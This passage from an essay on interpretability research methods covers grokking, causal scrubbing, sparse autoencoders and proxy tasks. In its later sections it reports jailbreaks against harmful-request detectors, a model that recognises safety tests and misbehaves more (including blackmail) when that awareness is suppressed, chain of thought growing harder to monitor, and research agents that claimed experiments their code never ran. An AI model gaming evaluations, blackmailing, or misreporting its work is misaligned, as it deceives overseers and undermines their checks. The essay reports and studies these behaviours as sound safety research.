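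Nobody could have defined these measures without first finding the five frequencies in the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive such measures from a completed mechanism, then look for that mechanism in earlier versions of the model. It says they have demonstrated this most completely in grokking. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't predict when the sudden change would come. Nanda now advises newcomers against studying such toy networks, because he doubts that the more specific findings carry over to real models.

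### Right predictions, wrong explanation

The follow-up paper shows that careful measurement can still support the wrong explanation. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on several mathematical groups. In the main case, the network is given two ways of reordering five objects and must name the single reordering that results from doing one after the other. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which uses a similar set-up, describes this as completing a multiplication table. The 120 possible reorderings make 14,400 pairs. The network is tested on new pairings of reorderings it saw in training, so it has to learn the rule.

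Building on an idea of Sam Marks's, Nanda proposed that the network turns each reordering into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and looks for the answer whose matrix matches the product. The algorithm for modular addition is a special case, in which the matrices are rotations. The team had four lines of evidence:

- Two quantities from the proposed algorithm explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's output.
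- The layers that read the inputs and write the answer consisted almost entirely of the predicted matrix entries.
- The team could recover the product matrices from the network's activations almost exactly.
- Removing the main product component raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

Nanda came up with the algorithm before the team got its key results, and he writes in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* that he felt very confident. He now uses the project as an example of complex predictions that come true for the wrong reasons.

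In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network and explained it differently. They began by "staring at the weights and activations", and found the clue in a histogram of one neuron's inputs. The inputs took only a few distinct values, one for each coset, which is a certain kind of subset of the reorderings, such as all those that put object 4 in first place. A neuron of this type receives two inputs that cancel when the answer belongs to its subset, so if the neuron for this example fires, object 4 is not in first place. Five objects and five places give 25 such facts, which are enough to identify the answer without multiplying matrices.

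Most of the earlier evidence fits this explanation too. A quantity that depends only on cosets is made up of a few of the same matrix components, so a network that uses cosets will appear to be full of them. Its outputs will correlate with the quantities that the matrix algorithm predicts, and removing the components will ruin its performance. Stander and colleagues could not find the matrix multiplication itself, except in a trivial case where each matrix is 1 or −1.

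Nanda advises choosing experiments whose results differ depending on which hypothesis is true. Stander and colleagues ran such an experiment to compare two explanations of how a network works, one based on cosets and the other on matrices. Each neuron outputs zero when its combined input is negative, so it misses half the cases in which the two inputs fail to cancel. If the network uses cosets, it should do better when each neuron outputs the absolute value of its combined input instead. The researchers made this change in 128 networks, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argue that the matrix explanation doesn't predict this improvement.

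The correction was also incomplete. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both papers had missed and combined the two explanations. In their account, the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors that the network has learned, and this produces the coset pattern. They tested each explanation by writing a program that uses it to compute a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. Across 100 networks, the coset explanation never gave a minimum above 0%. Their own gave a minimum of at least 95% for 45 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input, but gave no useful guarantee for about half of the 100. When they examined the networks where it failed, they found that many did depart from their explanation.

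Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset paper's interventions, with similar results, on a network where they knew the coset explanation could not hold. The interventions could have refuted that explanation, but passing them supported it only weakly. A high guarantee, by contrast, is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one may only mean that the researchers translated a partly correct idea into an overly cautious program.

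## What other researchers accept as proof

Wu and colleagues could guarantee a minimum accuracy because their networks were tiny. Researchers who study large language models have no comparable guarantee, so they must decide which weaker kinds of evidence to trust. Nanda relies on examples followed by measurement, but some of his colleagues would accept less evidence and others demand more.

### The signal of structure

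Olah and Jermyn argue that a researcher can sometimes trust what she sees before she has measured anything. She should look for what they call the "signal of structure", a pattern that can't be an artefact of measurement or come from anywhere except the object she is studying, even if she doesn't yet know what it reflects. Their main example is Robert Hooke's 17th-century picture of cells under a microscope, which shows rows of tiny chambers that a bad lens wouldn't produce by blurring or distorting the image.

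They think such a pattern holds up even if the researcher cherry-picked it. Hooke's cells would be just as real if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and reported none of them. The arithmetic supports this view when the pattern is intricate enough, because taking N looks multiplies the probability of a chance find by at most N. If noise would produce a pattern once in a trillion looks, a thousand looks still give at most one chance in a billion. Simple patterns turn up by chance much more often. In the BERT study, both annotators saw a pattern in about 14% of random sets of sentences, so anyone who read 20 random sets would have about a 95% chance of finding a pattern in at least one.

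Olah and Jermyn make an exception for saliency maps, pictures that highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer. With some methods, the crisp outline of a dog in a saliency map comes mostly from the photograph, so it is not evidence about the network, and the researcher needs some other argument or experiment. The BERT patterns had a similar weakness, since they came partly from the datasets.

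*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that this problem extends beyond saliency maps. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "significant" brain activity, because they had not corrected for the number of tests. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A researcher who thinks she has found signs of structure can therefore apply the same tool to a randomised network and see whether the pattern remains.

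A researcher can also misread a real pattern. In 2019, Olah and Nick Cammarata found a circuit in an image-recognition network in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. The example helped persuade much of the field that it had to untangle networks with tools such as sparse autoencoders before studying them. In October 2026, Cammarata withdrew that reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He writes that no later part of the network uses the combination, and that he never saw a second circuit like it. He calls his new account a working hypothesis, so it may also be wrong. But he and Olah had based a claim about networks in general on one striking case.

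Nanda would not have allowed that step, because one example can support only an existence claim. Olah and Jermyn don't oppose measurement, and they admit that qualitative work makes it very easy to fool oneself. They want researchers to distrust new metrics at first and keep checking them against examples, while Nanda puts more weight on using metrics to check what the examples suggested. Cammarata's figures are a good argument for doing both. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable. His preliminary audit of a more recent model suggests that roughly 90% have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. The two efforts used different models and tools, and he warns that the exact figure depends on the thresholds chosen.

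### Falsifiable claims and benchmarks

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, blame the appeal of individual examples for "illusory progress." Their two case studies are saliency maps and research on single neurons. A picture of what excites a neuron can make people feel they understand it, even if no one has made a claim that an experiment could refute. Leavitt and Morcos still encourage researchers to start from intuition, provided they turn it into a clear hypothesis that could fail. Nanda's order of work is close to this, but he worries less about the errors that examples cause and cares more about the hypotheses that nobody would have had without them.

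Six years later, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes the hypotheses of causal and mechanistic research as weakly to moderately falsifiable. It sets three conditions for a properly falsifiable claim about what is wrong inside a model: a stable component to intervene on, a predictable effect, and clear criteria for success or failure. "Removing this feature will halve the number of lies the model tells on these 500 prompts" comes much closer to meeting them than "This feature represents deception", which fails at least the last two.

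Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued in his Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (2023) that researchers should judge their tools as engineers would, by whether they help people find and fix faults. He complained of too many toy problems and hand-picked successes, and favoured tests with a known answer. In one benchmark, he and his colleagues planted a dozen trojans (hidden triggers that cause a chosen mistake) in an image classifier and scored tools by how well they helped people identify the triggers. He also trained small networks on secret labelling rules and challenged mechanistic interpretability researchers to recover them. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn did so within months.

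Researchers who plant a fault can check an explanation against a known answer, so a persuasive but wrong explanation fails. But a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose naturally, and a benchmark covers only the faults that somebody thought of planting. That is a serious gap if, as Nanda believes, the right explanation is usually one that nobody has thought of.

Nanda was wary of benchmarks in 2023, but he has since moved towards Casper's view. In December 2025, he and his co-authors thanked Casper in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as one of several people who had made its points earlier.

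### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, proposed a stricter test called causal scrubbing. It applies to a formal hypothesis, which specifies a simple computation and the part of the network that carries out each step. If the hypothesis is right, many of the network's activations should be interchangeable.

Suppose a researcher thinks a network decides whether a restaurant review is positive in a very simple way. Part A detects a word of praise, part B detects a negation such as "not", and the network answers "positive" if it finds praise and no negation. She tests this as follows:

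1. She takes a review from the dataset, such as "The soup was excellent", which has praise and no negation.
2. She replaces A's activations with those from another review that contains praise, chosen at random.
3. She replaces B's activations with those from another random review that has no negation.
4. She replaces the activations of every part that her hypothesis treats as irrelevant with those from a random review of any kind.
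5. She lets the network finish its computation, and repeats all this for many reviews.

In a deeper network, she works backwards from the output and makes the same kind of swap at every step. If she is right, the network should do about as well as before. Researchers usually report how much of its performance remains. For example, if the network's loss is 0.2 normally, 0.7 when its output has nothing to do with the review, and 0.3 after the swaps, then the network has kept (0.7 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.2), or 80%, of its performance.

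The procedure is useful because it also tests what the researcher left out. If the network relies on exclamation marks, step 4 scrambles that information and the score drops, even though she never thought of them. When Redwood tested a standard explanation of how small language models continue repeated text, the simple version recovered only part of the performance, and the team had to refine the explanation.

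A high score still doesn't prove the hypothesis. Someone who claims that every detail of the input matters permits no swaps and scores 100%, so readers also need to know how many swaps the hypothesis allowed. In the dispute about reordering five objects, for example, under the matrix explanation the network stores a separate matrix for each of the 120 reorderings. No two reorderings are then interchangeable where the network reads its inputs, so the explanation passes that part of the test automatically. The coset explanation could fail, because it implies that a neuron can't distinguish between the 24 reorderings in one coset.

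The score is also an average, so errors can cancel. If the researcher wrongly ignores one part that helps the network and another that hurts it, scrambling both may leave the loss unchanged. Swapping activations can also create combinations that no real input would produce, and the network may behave oddly on them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists self-repair among the reasons why interventions on large models don't give clean information.

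Nanda asks researchers for a hypothesis they can write down and try to refute, but not for a formal account of every part of the network. That standard seems right for large models. In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team describes interpretability as very good at qualitative insight but weak at being complete or precise, and causal scrubbing penalises such partial explanations. A researcher who claims to have explained a whole mechanism has less excuse for avoiding causal scrubbing.

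### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The features had far more structure than chance would produce, and the team kept improving the autoencoders' reconstruction scores. But the team still couldn't tell whether the tool was any good, because nobody knew what score was good enough.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Nanda, tried the autoencoders on a task that other people cared about, detecting when a user wants something harmful. Jailbreaks, wordings that trick a model into complying, made this difficult. The researchers trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts, including four jailbreaks, and then tested them on 3,850 prompts from different datasets with two new jailbreaks. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for instance by asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

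They compared a linear probe, which can use all of a model's activations, with probes limited to a few of the autoencoder's features. They expected the few-feature probes to work better on new jailbreaks, since a detector limited to a handful of clear concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental clues.

The linear probe on the original activations was nearly perfect, even on new kinds of prompt. A probe with a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, a probe did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations did worse on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had apparently discarded information the task required.

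The result is better evidence about autoencoders than about the safety of probes. When his interviewer at 80,000 Hours quoted a detection rate of 99.9%, Nanda replied that this was technically true but would impress people more than it should. The probe detects harmful requests, not harmful intent in the model, and people had not yet had much chance to attack such probes.

Smith and colleagues raise some objections to their own result. The model may not represent "harmful intent" as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder could be working as intended while the linear probe combines many concepts. The autoencoder also helped the probe, because its features exposed accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before the comparison, since the probe might otherwise have learned them.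 The comparison covered only one task, mostly at one layer of one model.

For these reasons the team didn't treat its own experiment as decisive, but other groups were getting similar results. Kantamneni and Engels (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes under difficult conditions, with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or shifts in the data. Autoencoder probes sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. The features at first looked promising for spotting accidental clues and poor data, but simpler methods did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers call their results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. They also suspect that reconstruction scores are a poor guide to usefulness.

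Sparse autoencoders did better when people didn't know what they were looking for. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about a contest in which Anthropic trained a hidden goal into a model and several teams tried to find it. A team with a sparse autoencoder won easily. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda concluded that autoencoders are "pretty great" for generating unexpected hypotheses but do worse than simple tools when the researcher already knows what concept to detect. By his account, then, autoencoders are mainly useful in the exploration stage.

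### Ending exploration with a proxy task

Nanda and his co-authors believe they would have learned this much sooner if they had started with tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* therefore changes the second half of his advice. A researcher should still explore freely for a limited time, but then look for a proxy task, which is measurable and can stand in for a goal nobody can test yet. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they know they are being tested, the proxy is to suppress that behaviour in a current model. To judge a proxy, she asks whether success on it would convince her that she had made progress towards the goal.

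In the September guide, validating an insight by measurement was enough. Now the test should also make sense to someone who doesn't care about interpretability. As Nanda said in the talk, insights can be true without being useful. On this view, showing that a feature "is causally meaningful" and seems to represent awareness of being tested is weaker evidence than showing that adding a certain vector makes the model blackmail people more often.

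The task can be modest, and the researcher may choose it after having the insight. Venhoff and Arcuschin tested their idea about backtracking by letting the base model write while the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. A successful prediction of this kind is enough for a project that aims to explain something. Comparisons with rival methods matter most when the researcher is recommending a method.

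The post's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour in existing safety tests had fallen to 0%, largely because it recognised the tests. The auditors computed a vector from the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about being tested and one not. Subtracting this vector while the model ran raised the rate to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The researchers still had to consider whether the vector contained something that made the model misbehave, so even a useful result needs the checks that Nanda recommends for any other.

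### Rewarding the wrong thing

The usual complaint about proxy tasks is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the pragmatic approach, calls this the approach's pervasive risk. Nanda and his co-authors agree that it is a real danger. Their example is a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a careless benchmark but miss strategic deception. They tell researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own proxy and to replace it when it no longer tracks the goal.

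Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic, found objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, according to the same post. The Sonnet audit supports his caution. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without changing how it behaved. The researchers could try to suppress the model's awareness of tests, but if they had simply picked the vector that produced the most blackmail, the 8% figure would have meant nothing.

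Other critics worry about basic science. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and thought that asking researchers to do so steers them away from important discoveries. The post concedes that this may be right and that some researchers should follow their curiosity. But it argues that too many already do, so an additional researcher would probably do more good working on a practical task.

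This reply depends on a guess about the field, and Nanda and his co-authors admit that they find it hard to tell what most researchers are doing. Their time limit is also less strict than it looks. In one place they advise against more than one extension without a proxy task, but in another they treat the limit as a check-in, after which a researcher may continue if she has ideas or sees progress. The looser version is easier to defend. One of Lindsey's projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and went on for a month or two without a clear goal before the researchers found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to its assistant persona. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project. Nanda and his co-authors attribute such successes to good taste and early access to new models, which most newcomers lack.

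Anthropic has since moved closer to the pragmatic view. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to mainly try to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, and now prioritizes research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens Nanda's advice to start by reading the chain of thought, at least for the newest models.

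Anthropic's substitute is open to the same doubts as the text it would replace. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Agents with this tool beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. But *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, objects that the describing model can invent thoughts, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words. It also argues more broadly that once a field keeps separate scores for understanding and results, the score for results displaces the one for understanding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, which is the right response to invented explanations,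 but these checks have to be repeated for each new finding that matters.

### Checking research done by agents

AI agents can now run many of these tests themselves, so measuring takes little effort, but it is hard to know whether to believe their reports. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) describes MechEvalAgent, a system that uses other agents to review an agent's plan, code and findings. It checks whether the code carries out the plan, whether another agent can reproduce the result, and whether the finding helps predict what happens in new cases.

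Some of the failures were basic. One agent claimed to have removed parts of a model to see what would change, but its code contained no such experiment. Another "validated" a circuit by checking whether each component was on the list it had been given, without running the model. A reader who saw only the write-ups would have counted both as quantitative evidence.

Prediction in new cases is the most interesting of Tan's checks. It is also the hardest to automate, because human reviewers disagree about whether a finding that generalises has to hold for another task, for another model or only as a broad idea. Tan also says his team doesn't yet know how to evaluate the evaluator. Until somebody does, a person has to read some of the code and raw outputs.
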